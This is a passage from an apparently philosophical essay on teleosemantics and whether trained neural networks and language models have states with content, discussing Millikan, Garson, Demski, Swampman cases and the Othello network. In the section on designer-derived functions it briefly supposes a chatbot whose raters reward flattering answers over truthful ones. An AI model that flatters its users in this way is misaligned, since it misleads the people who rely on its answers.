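Dretske saw that this could still leave the content open, and gave the example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in their home waters leads down to mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them will lead them up to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate mud with little oxygen, they have misrepresented where it is, but if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. The frog's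 state raises the same difficulty. If every small dark moving thing in the ancestral pond was a fly, the state indicated both flies and small dark moving things, but if some were specks of dirt, it never strictly indicated flies.

Shea doesn't require a system to divide neatly into producers and consumers. This makes his theory easier to apply to brains, and perhaps to artificial networks, because their parts are densely connected. He asks which relation between inner states and the world explains the system's success at its task. The frog's task is getting fed, and Withrington reports that Shea includes being nutritious in the content of the frog's inner state.

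Philosophers have often settled these disputes by appealing to what sounds right. In *How Frogs See the World* (2012), Peter Schulte proposed testing theories of content against the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour. Schulte and Neander both argue that Millikan's theory does badly on this test, because scientists explain vision by starting with the visible features of objects. Withrington accepts the test but thinks Schulte and Neander have misread the research on frogs and toads. The researchers describe the animals as recognising *prey*, and using a small moving shape to do so.

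Withrington extends the argument to animal calls. Common marmosets make a particular call only when they see insects, and other marmosets that hear a recording of it search a place where they have found insects before. The researchers take the call to signal insect food. If a call's content were whatever made responding to it beneficial, the marmoset call would mean "protein", which marmosets can't recognise. The vervet monkeys' leopard call would mean "leopard that is hungry or has cubs to feed", since other leopards are no threat. Withrington therefore requires that the content both makes the response beneficial and normally causes the signal, as insects do for the marmoset call.

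This seems a reasonable compromise, though it depends on what counts as a cause. Neander would say that a frog's eye responds to the look of a fly, not to its being a fly. Biologists who write "prey recognition" also may not mean to choose among the philosophers' options. Withrington accepts that other contents might be useful for other purposes, such as explaining the early stages of visual processing.

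### The false alarm and the accurate forecast

In all these versions, selection favours success in living or acting, and accuracy matters because it helps animals to eat, escape and breed. In Demski's formula, the optimisation targets accuracy itself. Optimising for success and optimising for accuracy can produce different results, even in very simple cases.

Suppose a monkey hears a rustle in the grass. One rustle in a hundred comes from a predator, and predators never approach without a rustle. Fleeing costs 1 and always works. A monkey that stays put when there is a predator gets caught, which costs 200. The expected cost of staying is 0.01 × 200 = 2, so fleeing is the better choice. More generally, it pays to flee when

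200p > 1

where p is the chance of a predator, or in other words when that chance is above 0.5%. Selection will favour an alarm state that makes the monkey flee at every rustle, and 99 of every 100 alarms will be false.

Now suppose that engineers train a system to report the chance of a predator after a rustle. They use the same kind of score that trained the letter network. If the system reports probability q, its average error is

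−0.01 log₂ q − 0.99 log₂(1 − q)

which is lowest, at about 0.08 bits, when q is 1%. If the system could answer only "predator" or "no predator", and training rewarded only correct answers, it would do best to say "no predator" every time.

| Policy | Cost over 100 rustles | Correct about the predator |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every rustle as a predator | 100 | 1 time in 100 |
| Treat no rustle as a predator | 200 | 99 times in 100 |
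| Detect predators perfectly | 1 | 100 times in 100 |

Selection can favour accuracy here. A perfect detector would cut the monkey's losses by 99 units over 100 rustles, so it would evolve if growing and running it took less than that. But a mutation that silenced the alarm would raise the monkey's accuracy from 1% to 99% and double its losses. The best policy also depends on how much the monkey loses by being caught. If it lost only 50 units, its average loss from staying would be 0.5 and selection would eliminate the alarm, but the trained system would still output 1%.

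Papineau concludes that when vervet monkeys call "eagle" at clouds and aeroplanes, the call still means "eagle". The same reasoning applies to the rustles. Compared with never fleeing, a monkey that always flees saves 199 on the one true alarm and wastes 1 on each of the 99 false ones. Its whole advantage comes from the one time there is a predator, so the alarm means that there is a predator, even though it is nearly always false. Something can have a function that it rarely performs. Papineau compares the call to sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs although almost all die without doing so.

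The alarm could instead mean that the chance of a predator is above 0.5%, which would make it true at every rustle. Papineau's definition rules this out, because a 1% chance does not *ensure* that fleeing does any good. This argument depends on the word "ensure", and a biologist might well say that selection favoured fleeing because the chance was high enough. Still, "predator" has the advantage that it would stay the same if fleeing took slightly less effort, whereas the 0.5% threshold would change.

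The other theories give different results. If the sound of rustling triggers the alarm, then on Neander's theory the alarm means that something is rustling, and it is true all 100 times. On Dretske's strict definition, the alarm has never indicated predators, because the probability of a predator given the alarm is 0.01 rather than 1. Selection therefore can't have recruited it for indicating them. Shea's theory allows a weak correlation. The alarm raises the chance of a predator from zero to 1%, which explains how monkeys that rely on it escape.

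The alarm is the hardest case for Demski's formula. Selection did not optimise the alarm to be right about predators, and if it had, it would have removed the alarm. The alarm does match the rustling, but selection didn't reward that match for its own sake either. Taken strictly, the formula seems to leave the alarm without meaning, which is awkward because biologists treat alarm calls as standard examples of meaningful animal signals.

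The formula works better for the trained system, whose report means that predators cause one rustle in a hundred. This report would be false only if the true frequency were different, so it isn't made false by the grass being empty or by a leopard jumping out. Unlike the alarm, which is about what is in the grass now, the report is about how often rustles of this kind come from predators.

On a producer–consumer theory, the report has no content until something uses it. A monkey's brain might estimate the chance of a predator and pass the estimate to a separate mechanism that makes the monkey flee if it is above 0.5%. That mechanism works well only if the estimate matches the real frequency, so teleosemantics and Demski's formula now give the estimate the same meaning. This arrangement would be useful to a monkey that had several decisions to make, such as whether to flee, stop feeding or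 fetch its infant, each with a different threshold. Similarly, Berke and colleagues' simulated agents came to preserve the order of a resource's levels once they had many tasks. Success and accuracy therefore differ most for states with a single use, and less for states that guide many kinds of action.

Even beliefs with many uses might sometimes be useful because they are false. Papineau considers the possibility that most people overestimate their social standing, and that this has the function of keeping them enterprising. He answers that the belief has two functions, boosting confidence and guiding actions towards what the person wants, just as earlobes can help with both hearing and losing heat. Only the guiding function fixes the belief's content. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest for the prize money needs their belief about their popularity to be true. The answer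 is sensible, but it shows that being selected for an effect isn't enough to make the effect relevant to meaning, so the theory also needs the idea of guiding behaviour.

### Does the formula go in a circle?

Demski's formula explains meaning in terms of accurate reflection. But a state is accurate only if the world is as the state represents it, so its accuracy depends on what it means. The formula therefore seems to presuppose the meaning it is supposed to explain.

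One reply is to define reflection without mentioning content. *Teleosemantics!* does this by treating fit as mutual information. But a dial that reads backwards can have as much mutual information with what it measures as a correct dial does, and Demski can exclude it only by appealing to an intended way of decoding.

Millikan raises a further problem for this reply by arguing that carrying correlational information cannot be a function at all. A correlation between red things and a type of visual state holds across everyone who has such states, and one person's visual system can't have the function of making other people's visual systems respond correctly to red. When it works properly, its states do carry information, but on her view this is a side effect, like the thumping of the heart. The argument is less convincing for learning, which can shape all of an individual's later states together.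 Neander offers another reply, which appeals to causes instead of correlations. A visual system can have the function of entering a certain state in response to red without having the function of maintaining a correlation.

We also avoid the circularity if we define accuracy only at the output. During pretraining, the training program pairs each of a language model's output numbers with a particular token, so it can calculate the error without assuming anything about what the model's internal states mean.

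The drawback of this standard is that it doesn't apply directly to the internal states. A training objective scores outputs, and training alters the hidden states only as a way of improving those outputs. The formula would then give meaning to the Othello network's predicted moves but not to the states that track its discs. It would also make a language model's outputs accurate or inaccurate only about text, because pretraining changes the model's weights according to how probable words are given the words before them. Williams points out that probable continuations of a text also tend to be appropriate, at least when the training data are good and plentiful, but their appropriateness isn't what drives the changes to the weights.

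A third option is to let the consumer determine what a state is supposed to reflect. In the Othello network, the consumers are later layers, which use the states that track discs to work out which moves are legal. Suppose that training gave these layers the function of predicting legal moves. They perform this function in the usual way only if the "mine" state occurs when the disc belongs to the player about to move. When researchers flip the network's state for a disc, they produce the "mine" state in the wrong circumstances, so the state is false. This account gives a reason to call the state a mistake, which probes and interventions could not provide, and it doesn't require the training objective to mention discs.

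However, this reply largely replaces the formula with ordinary teleosemantics, because the state gets its content from what the later layers needed, and its accuracy is a means to their success. The dispute about the frog also arises here. The later layers may have needed the disc to be "mine", or only the list of moves to be of a certain kind.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that natural selection can fix a state's content only if the system already puts such states to organised use, which teleosemantics presupposes but doesn't explain. The theory isn't circular, because natural selection doesn't involve representation, but it leaves open how that organised use arises. Teleosemanticists can accept this, since they set out to explain what determines a state's content, not how the first representational systems came about. Early in a network's training,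 later layers may not yet use a state in any organised way, and then appealing to those layers as its consumers gives the state no content, true or false.

### What a lie means

In a footnote to *Teleosemantics & Swampman* (2025), Demski raises lying as a possible counterexample to the formula. Someone who says "the sun is green today" to deceive has not chosen the words to fit the world, but the sentence still means that the sun is green today, since otherwise it would not be a lie.

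Demski finds a problem with the answer that the lie means what the speaker is trying to make the listener believe. If meaning in general is what something is optimised to communicate, then the listener's belief must also get its meaning from what it is optimised to communicate, either to other people or to the listener's future self. The meaning of those later thoughts would depend on still later ones, without end. The answer also doesn't separate what a sentence means from what a speaker hopes to achieve with it. In an example from *Teleosemantics!*, someone says "your hair is a mess" simply because they have noticed it. The listener may conclude that the speaker dislikes them, or that the two of them are close enough for teasing, but the words mean neither.

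Demski prefers to look at the whole community of speakers. People correct those who misuse words and disapprove of those who lie, which keeps words matched to things. This optimises the language for accuracy even when an individual speaker doesn't. If Demski called a hose a "wire", a listener could rightly say that *Demski* means a hose, but also that "wire" does not mean hose, because the community's efforts to maintain the word's usual use are stronger than one person's misuse.

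The community has regulated how people use and combine "sun", "green" and "today", but it has probably never corrected or approved the sentence about the green sun, since few people can have said it before. Papineau gives the same kind of explanation for new thoughts and for the dances honeybees use to direct one another to nectar. A dance may indicate a distance and direction that no bee has indicated before. It gets its function from the dance system as a whole, which selection favoured because it led bees to food.

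Demski's answer fits well with how languages work, but it relies on people who already have thoughts with content. To recognise a lie, someone must know what the sentence means and believe that the speaker thinks otherwise. Appealing to the community can therefore explain what words mean only if something else explains what thoughts mean. The account isn't necessarily circular, since the formula could apply separately to thoughts, through whatever process makes each person's beliefs fit the world. But then the answer to the problem of lies doesn't help explain what those beliefs mean.

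It is also unclear how much ordinary speech people optimise for accuracy. Demski discusses the view that rational agents choose all their words for the consequences, in which case none of their speech would have meaning under the formula. He replies that such agents can still adopt accuracy as a goal in particular situations, because it helps them cooperate. That is very likely true of people, but it makes accuracy a means to something else, as in teleosemantics.

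Teleosemantics can explain lies without appealing to norms. Jacob (2015), in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, counts it as a strength of Millikan's theory that it covers both mental states and the conventional signs of a language. Listeners are the consumers of sentences. They keep jumping when they hear "there is a snake behind you" because jumping has helped them often enough when there was a snake. That history gives the sentence its content, and a liar's use of it is false for the same reason that a false alarm is. As with the alarm, true uses don't have to be in the majority if they are valuable enough.

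Withrington describes a natural version of the lie. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the flashes that *Photinus* females use to answer *Photinus* males, then eat the males that come to mate. On Millikan's theory the imitation is a false signal. Males respond to such flashes because of past occasions when a willing female of their own kind was there. Withrington notes that this is controversial, because Millikan's theory requires selection to have fitted a signal's producers and consumers to each other, and the predator and her victim don't share a history of cooperation. Human liars don't raise this difficulty, since they usually belong to the community whose honest exchanges gave the words their use.

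## Does training supply the right kind of history, and is a history needed?

A teleosemanticist who calls the flipped disc in the Othello network a mistake has to assume that training gave the network's later layers the function of predicting legal moves. Hearts got their function over generations of reproducing animals, but the Othello network had no ancestors, since the researchers built one network and repeatedly adjusted its weights. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether something without ancestors can acquire a function, and their arguments about brain cells and rocks bear directly on trained networks.

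### Functions without ancestors

Millikan's theory gives functions directly only to copies. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, defends this restriction, counting B as a copy of A in some respect if B is that way because A was, so that if A had been different, B would have been correspondingly different. A photocopy is a copy of the words on the original page, but a child's left arm is not a copy of a parent's, because a parent who lost an arm in childhood can still have a child with two. Genes are copies, and hearts get functions indirectly because copied genes have the function of building them.

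Millikan introduced the restriction to exclude things like the water cycle. Like the man's grip on the electrified pole, the water cycle keeps itself going without being for anything. The theory requires selection as well as copying. Things with some feature must have produced an effect more often than things without it, and this difference must help explain why the feature spread.

Justin Garson thinks selection is needed but copying isn't. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), he appeals to 1960s experiments on kittens. When researchers covered one of a kitten's eyes from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye, and they stayed that way after the cover came off. Covering both eyes didn't have this effect, so disuse alone can't explain it. The synapses (connections between neurons) that served the open eye had displaced those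 that served the covered one. Synapses don't copy themselves; some just last while others disappear. Even so, we can explain why a neuron has connections only from the open eye by saying that those connections carry visual information.

On Garson's theory, a trait's function is any activity that helped it reproduce more, or last longer, than others in a population. The argument for the theory is that philosophers accepted the older selected-effects theory because it separates functions from accidents, explains why a trait is there and allows for malfunction. Selection among synapses does all of this too, so anyone who accepted the older theory for these reasons has no grounds for requiring that traits reproduce.

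Another of Garson's examples, which Roloff discusses, is closer to machine learning. In an octopus, a neuron that detects crabs connects to one neuron that triggers attack and another that triggers retreat. The octopus attacks a crab and gets hurt, and the pain weakens the first connection. On Garson's account, the second now has the function of making the octopus retreat from crabs. Under Hebb's rule, by contrast, two neurons that often fire together become more likely to do so again. If no connection loses out as a result, Garson thinks the rule can strengthen existing functions but can't create new ones.

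### Rocks in a tumbler

Garson's theory applies only within a population, and most of its critics attack this condition. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard rocks remain. Without the condition, hardness would have the function of resisting erosion, and a hard rock that wore away would be malfunctioning. Garson at first answered that scattered rocks are not a population, because how fast one erodes doesn't affect the others. Neander then imagined a pile of rocks that grind against each other in the waves. Garson replied that each member of a population must affect many others, not just its neighbours. In response, Brandon Conley imagined a machine that shakes the rocks until they have all collided.

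Garson has since revised the theory in response to these cases. It now requires members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects by using shared resources. Two mice racing for one food pellet meet this condition, because the winner leaves nothing for the loser. Rocks in a tumbler don't meet it, because they damage each other without using up anything the others need.

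Roloff was writing about the earlier versions, but one of the objections still has some force. Two octopuses that hunt the same crab compete for the food that keeps their neurons alive. Their neurons therefore seem to affect one another's survival, and the population starts to include cells in several animals, whereas Garson wanted to explain a contest between two connections in one brain. Roloff also argues that functions acquired by lasting longer are at best a marginal case. Without copying, a feature can outlast its rivals but can't spread. The whole individual also lasts, with nearly all its features, so we learn why that individual is still there but not why it has one feature rather than another.

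Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, instead accepts that a rock's hardness has the function of resisting erosion, though only in a weak and uninteresting way. Biologists don't agree on what a population is, and many of their models of natural selection leave out competition. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can use don't compete, yet selection favours the strain that divides faster. For Bourrat, functions come in degrees, depending on how much adaptation selection has produced, and he accepts that representation could be a matter of degree as well.

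### Selection with one candidate

Gradient descent is the standard name for the step-by-step nudging of weights that trained the letter network. It repeatedly applies the rule

θ′ = θ − ε∇L(θ)

where θ is the list of all the network's weights and L is its error. ∇L(θ) gives the rate at which the error would rise if each weight increased, and ε sets the size of the step. There is only ever one list of weights, with no pool of rival networks from which to keep the best. On the face of it, nothing is being selected.

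A defender can reply that gradient descent selects among steps, because at each point it picks, out of all the weight changes of the same small size, the one that lowers the error fastest. This is a fair description, but the rejected steps never happen, so they meet neither Millikan's definition nor Garson's. Millikan's requires actual things that lacked the feature and did worse, and Garson's requires individuals that affect one another.

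Still, it would be odd if having rivals decided whether a network has functions. Engineers can also train a network by making many copies, altering each copy's weights slightly at random, and moving the original towards the copies that did best. These copies are real rivals, but with enough of them and small enough alterations, the network moves in almost the same direction as it would under gradient descent. So two networks could end up with nearly the same weights, for nearly the same reasons, and only one of them would have functions. In both networks, a certain weight is large because making it larger improved the predictions. Garson's own argument against requiring copies seems to apply to requiring rivals too.

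Training also produces some competition between weights within a single network. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the correct output is 1. If both start at 0, gradient descent raises each to 0.5. If w₁ starts at 0.9 instead, only 0.1 of the error remains, and w₂ rises only to 0.05. The more of the error one weight removes, the less the other grows. This resembles the competition between the kitten's synapses, though it is a stretch to call the remaining error a resource that the weights use. Gradient descent's dependence on error also distinguishes it from Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection whether or not the result is good.

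But if we drop the requirement of rivals, we have the problem of the rocks again. A ball that rolls slowly through honey to the bottom of a bowl follows nearly the same rule, with its height in place of the error, yet nobody thinks that the ball's position has the function of being low.

Bourrat's idea of degrees may help here. Bourrat argues that selection without reproduction is usually uninteresting because it can't build anything complex. When organisms reproduce, a useful mutation spreads and later mutations add to it. Without reproduction, improvements can't spread, so random changes will almost certainly never add up to an eye or a heart. Gradient descent is an exception that Bourrat doesn't discuss. It works on a single network that never reproduces, but improvements accumulate because each step starts from the result of the last and is far from random. That is how the Othello network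 came to predict legal moves almost perfectly. By this measure, the network's functions would be strong and the ball's would be negligible.

### Functions that come from designers

Roloff suggests a different way to explain the octopus, using Millikan's distinction between direct and derived functions. The octopus inherited a mechanism whose function is to strengthen connections that lead to successful behaviour. Each connection the mechanism strengthens acquires a derived function from it, so we don't need to find a population of connections. Conley makes the same proposal. Garson finds the proposal convoluted and says it leaves the restriction to copies unexplained.

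The proposal fits machine learning well. A training program has the function of producing networks that score well on some task. It may even have this function by Millikan's strict standard, because engineers copy programs that train networks well and abandon those that don't. The weights that such a program produces would then have derived functions, whether or not gradient descent is a kind of selection. The ball in the honey would have no such function, because nobody made the bowl to lower balls. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point to designers, arguing that AI systems go through selection at least as much as other artefacts do because building them involves so many choices between designs.

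The drawback is that the functions now seem to depend on people who already have purposes and thoughts. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* traces the chain for a language model: gradient descent optimised the model, people optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people. If purposes come from earlier purposes, the chain either goes back forever or starts with a purpose that didn't come from another one. Demski thinks that looking for a special first source is "chasing a ghost", and that there is no such deep difference between a person's goals and a hammer's purpose.

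A commenter on Demski's post distinguishes two kinds of intentionality, the philosophical term for being about something. Intentionality is *original* if no other intentionality brought it about, and *intrinsic* if it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. It can be intrinsic without being original. A sheepdog's ability to see sheep is partly the work of breeders who had thoughts about sheep, but its perceptions are still about sheep even if the breeders are dead and nobody is watching. A network's states could likewise be about something because of what its makers did, without depending on anyone's interpretation now.

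Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that language models have intrinsic meaning in this sense, and they contrast this with ants whose tracks happen to form a word. Garson similarly holds that a selection process can involve minds, as when people select artefacts, without making the resulting function depend on what anyone now thinks or wants.

A network could also acquire conflicting functions from two sources. Developers might want a chatbot to tell the truth, while the people who rate its answers favour flattering ones. A state inside the chatbot could then have one function from the developers' purpose and another from what the raters rewarded. Harriet Fagerberg objects that Garson's theory allows such conflicts, as when an antibody evolved to attack foreign particles but selection within the body has turned it against healthy tissue. Garson accepts that these conflicts are real and points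 out that the older theory allows them too, because selection can favour different things in individuals and in groups. However, anyone who bases a theory of content on such functions would still have to explain which of the two fixes what the chatbot's state means.

If a trained network can get functions in any of these ways, its history of optimisation could give its states content, as an animal's history does on the usual teleosemantic view. If it can't, training may still make the network's states match the world, but those states would have no content on a theory that ties content to selection.

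### A duplicate without a past

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson described the best-known case of a creature with no history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an atom-for-atom replica of Davidson, called Swampman, which walks and talks as he does. Critics of teleosemantics argue that Swampman obviously has thoughts about the world, although no history of selection gave its brain any functions. Even Papineau, who denies that Swampman represents anything, finds this intuition appealing. It may be doubtful that Swampman could think about Davidson's wife, whom it has never met, but it seems odd to deny that it could notice that the water it is standing in is wet.

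An untrained network whose random weights happen to equal those of the trained letter network is a kind of Swampman. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss the same case with two language models. One goes through both stages of training, and the other has the same weights by coincidence, without having received any data. They conclude that the second model's states are not about anything, because without a causal history they carry no information about the world, and without a history of selection or learning nothing determines which of the model's outputs are successes and which are failures.

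The first reason is weaker than the second. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the states lack these relations at least at the moment of creation. But if someone then fed the stream of letters to the random duplicate of the letter network, its activations would track the hidden process from the start, just as the trained network's do. The duplicate would still lack a function, and so a standard by which its states could be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even a brief period of further training would begin to give it a function.

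In their other case, which a reviewer suggested, the second model has a history, but a shorter one. It goes through pretraining only, and by luck arrives at the weights the first model reached after both stages. They think its states have whatever content pretraining can give. But some of the first model's states may owe their content to the later stage, when people's preferences shaped them, and the matching states in the second model would lack that content.

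So two files could be identical in every bit and still differ in what their states mean. No probe or intervention could reveal the difference, since the two models would respond to everything in the same way. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, reports two standard complaints about historical theories that apply here. One is that they make content unknowable when the history is unknown, and the other is that they leave content without causal or explanatory power. A defender can answer the first that we often have to learn a thing's history from records, as with a forged banknote that is physically perfect. The second is harder, because content was supposed to help explain what a system does.

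Such coincidences will not happen in practice. Even for a network with just a thousand weights, each stored in 16 random bits, the chance of matching a given set of weights is one in 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, a number with 4,817 digits. By contrast, if a trained model's weights had been different, ordinary copies of it would have been different too. They are therefore copies in Millikan's sense and can inherit functions from the original.

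### Optimised, or only as if

In 2025 Demski argued that "optimised" in the 2023 formula can mean two things. A thing is *historically* optimised if an optimiser shaped it. It is *structurally* optimised if we can predict its features well by supposing that it was optimised, whatever its origin. We can predict much about Swampman by supposing that its eyes are for seeing and its beliefs are for fitting the world, just as we can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by supposing that they aim at winning. Swampman is therefore structurally optimised, and its thoughts have meaning in the structural sense, though at first not in the historical sense.

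A drawback of the structural reading is that it gives meaning to accidents. Gas particles pass through so many arrangements across space and time that some will eventually spell out "1+1=2". One might object that the hypothesis of a purpose is a poor one because it fails to predict how gases behave in general. Demski replies that we have to be able to consider things one at a time, and the hypothesis predicts this patch of gas at this moment very well. In a footnote, he is less certain and suggests that perhaps we should take the surroundings into account.

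A supporter of structural optimisation could also resist this conclusion by requiring that a thing make some use of its own states, which would exclude the gas but not Swampman. The pattern in the gas looks like a true sum only to someone who already uses our numerals. In another notation, the same shapes could be a false sum or a name. Nothing about the gas favours one notation, just as nothing about a set of cups favours reading them as macaques. Swampman's brain states don't depend on an outside reader in this way, because other parts of the same brain respond to them.

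Demski also considers ways of keeping the historical reading without denying that Swampman thinks. One is that the inventor of the thought experiment did the optimising, by choosing a replica with a coherent mind out of all the bodies that lightning might have made. A commenter supports this by pointing out that most humans assembled at random would have nonsensical memories. But choosing which case to describe doesn't shape anything in the swamp. Demski's more serious suggestion is that Swampman's brain starts to optimise its thoughts as soon as it looks around and corrects itself, so they quickly acquire meaning. The writing in the gas falls apart before this can happen. Demski's suggestion matches what Coelho Mollo and Millière say about further training, though it leaves Swampman's first thoughts without meaning.

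Demski treats the choice between the two readings as open. On the historical reading, a state has content because it has a certain kind of past. On the structural reading, it has content because of a present pattern, and optimisation is just the usual cause of such patterns.

### How content is acquired and what it consists in

James Diacoumis, whose comment on an earlier post prompted Demski's discussion, objects that the structural reading is no longer teleosemantics. Nothing has optimised Swampman's thoughts. If we describe them as optimised only because the description is useful, then their content no longer depends on the history that was supposed to constitute it. Demski agrees that this is probably right about how philosophers have used the word "teleosemantics", but thinks the important insight survives.

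Diacoumis prefers to separate how a system acquires content from what that content consists in. Of the positions considered here, this one most clearly supports the claim that systems normally acquire content through optimisation. But it holds that the content consists in the present roles of the mechanisms that produce and use the system's states, not in a history of optimisation. Swampman has the same mechanisms as anyone else, so its thoughts have content from the start. The "1+1=2" in the gas has no such mechanisms, and Diacoumis calls it an "empty vehicle" that a passing reader could put to use.

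Supposing that the states of the fully trained letter network have content, the three views give different verdicts on related cases.

| Case | Historical optimisation | Structural optimisation | Present role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network early in training | Content, often wrong | Little or none | Only if later layers already use the states |
| A random network with the trained weights | None until it learns | Content | Content |
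| "1+1=2" in a gas | None | Content, on Demski's account | None |

Diacoumis admits that the view has problems. One is that a state may have several consumers, and present facts may not determine which of them matters. In ordinary teleosemantics, past selection picks out the relevant consumer. Error raises a similar difficulty. Suppose lightning produces a faulty copy of the Othello network, in which the "mine" state for one square occurs whenever the disc there belongs to the opponent. If a trained network had this fault, we could say that the state is false. With the copy, we could just as well say that the state means "yours" and that the later layers respond to it badly, because the present roles are the same on both descriptions.

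Hundertmark argues, concentrating on theories by Timothy Schroeder and Bence Nanay, that every version of teleosemantics without history faces a dilemma of this general kind. For Schroeder, a state represents prey only if the system that produces it tends to change the state when there is no prey. For Nanay, a state that guides action represents something if carrying information about that thing would contribute to the organism's fitness, and this contribution requires a consumer that tends to put the information to good use. Both theories therefore rely on dispositions, meaning what a system would do under certain conditions, and they need to specify those conditions.

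One option is to hold the organism's actual body and surroundings fixed. Information about a nearby beetle would then do nothing for the fitness of a toad whose tongue is paralysed, so the toad's visual state would stop representing beetles as soon as the paralysis began. That is implausible, since a toad can presumably see a beetle that it can't catch. The other option is to ask what would happen under standard conditions. In the same way, a sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble because it would dissolve if it were unwrapped. But then something has to determine which conditions are standard for a toad, and Hundertmark thinks the most plausible candidates are design and past selection, either of which would make history part of the theory.

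This is a serious problem for Diacoumis's view too, because it also depends on a standard for how Swampman's mechanisms work when nothing is wrong with them. One could borrow the standard from Davidson, whose brain does have a history, but then Swampman's thoughts would depend on a man it has never met. One could instead define standard conditions as those that would keep Swampman alive. That may work for an organism, but it doesn't work for a random network, which isn't alive. The dilemma makes error harder to explain using only present facts, which gives some indirect support to the historical reading, though it doesn't prove that content consists in history.

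### Is representation like water?

Millikan and Papineau defend the historical reading more directly, by arguing that Swampman is the wrong kind of evidence. They aim to discover what representation is, as chemists discovered what water is, rather than analyse our everyday concept of it. Hilary Putnam imagined a liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition. Nobody thinks this refutes the chemists' account of water, because XYZ wouldn't be water. Similarly, on Millikan's view, Swampman isn't a real thinker, because the members of a scientific kind resemble one another for a reason and Swampman resembles a thinking person only by accident.

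Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that the comparison with water fails. Water is made of H₂O and covers 71% of the Earth, but only the first makes it water, because it explains how water behaves. So even if everything that represents has a history of selection, that history must also explain how those things behave. The history of Davidson's brain doesn't explain how it behaves now, at least not in the same way, since Swampman's brain behaves identically without that history.

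In 2022 Papineau replied that the essence of a kind explains why certain features so often occur together across its members, and need not explain how each member works. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have keen senses, an ability to swoop and large mouths or beaks. They share these features because selection favoured the same equipment in everything that hunts insects in the air, not because of what they are made of or because they inherited the features from a common ancestor. Papineau argues that representation is similar. Representing systems in very different animals tend to have a range of related states, recognise the same thing from varied evidence, build complex representations out of simpler ones and improve through learning. On his account, these features occur together because selection repeatedly shaped animals to fit their behaviour to their circumstances. He therefore identifies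 representation with having that sort of history, and denies that Swampman represents anything.

This answers Schulte's objection as it stands, but it makes the theory depend on what kinds of things exist. Papineau acknowledges that if creatures like Swampman were common, scientists would not have found a history of selection behind every case of representation. The argument also leaves the status of trained networks unsettled. Many have several features from Papineau's list, and training could explain why, but they acquired those features without natural selection. If we widen the kind to include them, its essence becomes something like having a history of optimisation for success, which would support the strongest reading of the claim about training. Otherwise, a trained network might have no more claim to representation than Swampman.

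Andrew Richmond's *What Really Lives in the Swamp?* (2025) defends the Swampman thought experiment against Millikan and others. Richmond argues that Swampman can teach us about a scientific kind without being a member of it, and that we should treat such cases as illustrations of how scientists reason. Richmond compares their logic to that of common experimental methods. Experimenters often set up situations that would never arise naturally to find out what an explanation depends on. Swampman can help in a similar way, by removing the history and leaving everything else in place.

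The random duplicate of the Othello network does the same for research on trained models. If researchers flipped a disc in its internal state, its predictions would change just as the original's do, and the explanation would be that the network uses an internal record of the board. That explanation doesn't mention training, which favours Diacoumis's view that content consists in a network's present structure and that training is how the network comes to have it. But the explanation covers only what the network uses, and it would work just as well if the record were neither true nor false. When researchers count the prediction of an illegal move as an error, they rely on the task for which they trained the original network, and nobody trained the duplicate for any task.

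## Are the states of a text predictor about the text or about the world?

Paris is further north than Montreal, at about 49 degrees against 45.5. Suppose most people believe the reverse, because Montreal has colder winters, and a language model has learned the mistake from their writing. One of the model's internal states varies with the latitude of whichever city the text mentions. Its value matches the true latitude to within a degree for nearly every city, including Paris at 49, but it is 52 for Montreal. Whether that value is an error depends on whether the state represents Montreal's actual latitude or the latitude implied by what people write.

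| What the state might be about | Its content when the text mentions Montreal | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The text | A word from a certain group has just appeared | Yes |
| Word statistics | "Montreal" appears in the kinds of context typical of places at 52 degrees | Yes |
| Human beliefs | People take Montreal to be at about 52 degrees | Yes |
| The city | Montreal is at about 52 degrees | No |

The text is the most proximal of these candidates and the city is the most distal. A city's location affects what people believe, which affects what they write, which in turn affects the model's training. For most cities all four contents would be true together, so the training data hardly distinguish between them. The frog's detector raised a similar choice between flies and small dark moving things, but the causal chain from a city to a language model also includes people's beliefs.

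### The octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text has no way of connecting words with the things they refer to. In their story, which Williams retells, two English speakers stranded on separate islands find telegraphs joined by an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and, without knowing any English, learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. Its replies resemble those the other castaway would have sent, but it has no way of connecting the signal for "coconut" with coconuts.

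Bender and Koller were asking whether such a system understands language, but the story raises the same doubt about representation. They expected the octopus to fail at unfamiliar requests, such as a request for instructions on building a coconut catapult. Language models often answer such requests plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière make the octopus more capable and allow that the castaways might never notice the change. Many people will still feel that the octopus's messages mean nothing, so this intuition doesn't depend on poor performance.

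*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a point similar to that of the octopus example. It says that when a model learns that "Paris" goes with "France" and "capital", it learns patterns in human language about the world, not patterns in the world. This is right about the model's evidence, but a system's states can be about something other than the evidence it receives. A frog receives only light from a fly, yet most theories of content allow its states to be about something beyond the light.

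The story also covers only the first stage of training a chatbot. The octopus learns to continue messages, as a model does in pretraining, but nobody on the islands rewards it for getting facts about coconuts right.

### Information at second hand

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the difficulty the vector grounding problem, after the symbol grounding problem Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every word is defined only by more Chinese words. He proposed linking words to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one kind of representation to another, and doesn't explain what connects the sensory representations to the world. They make the same objection to linking a word with other words, with what another speaker has in mind, or with entries in a database.

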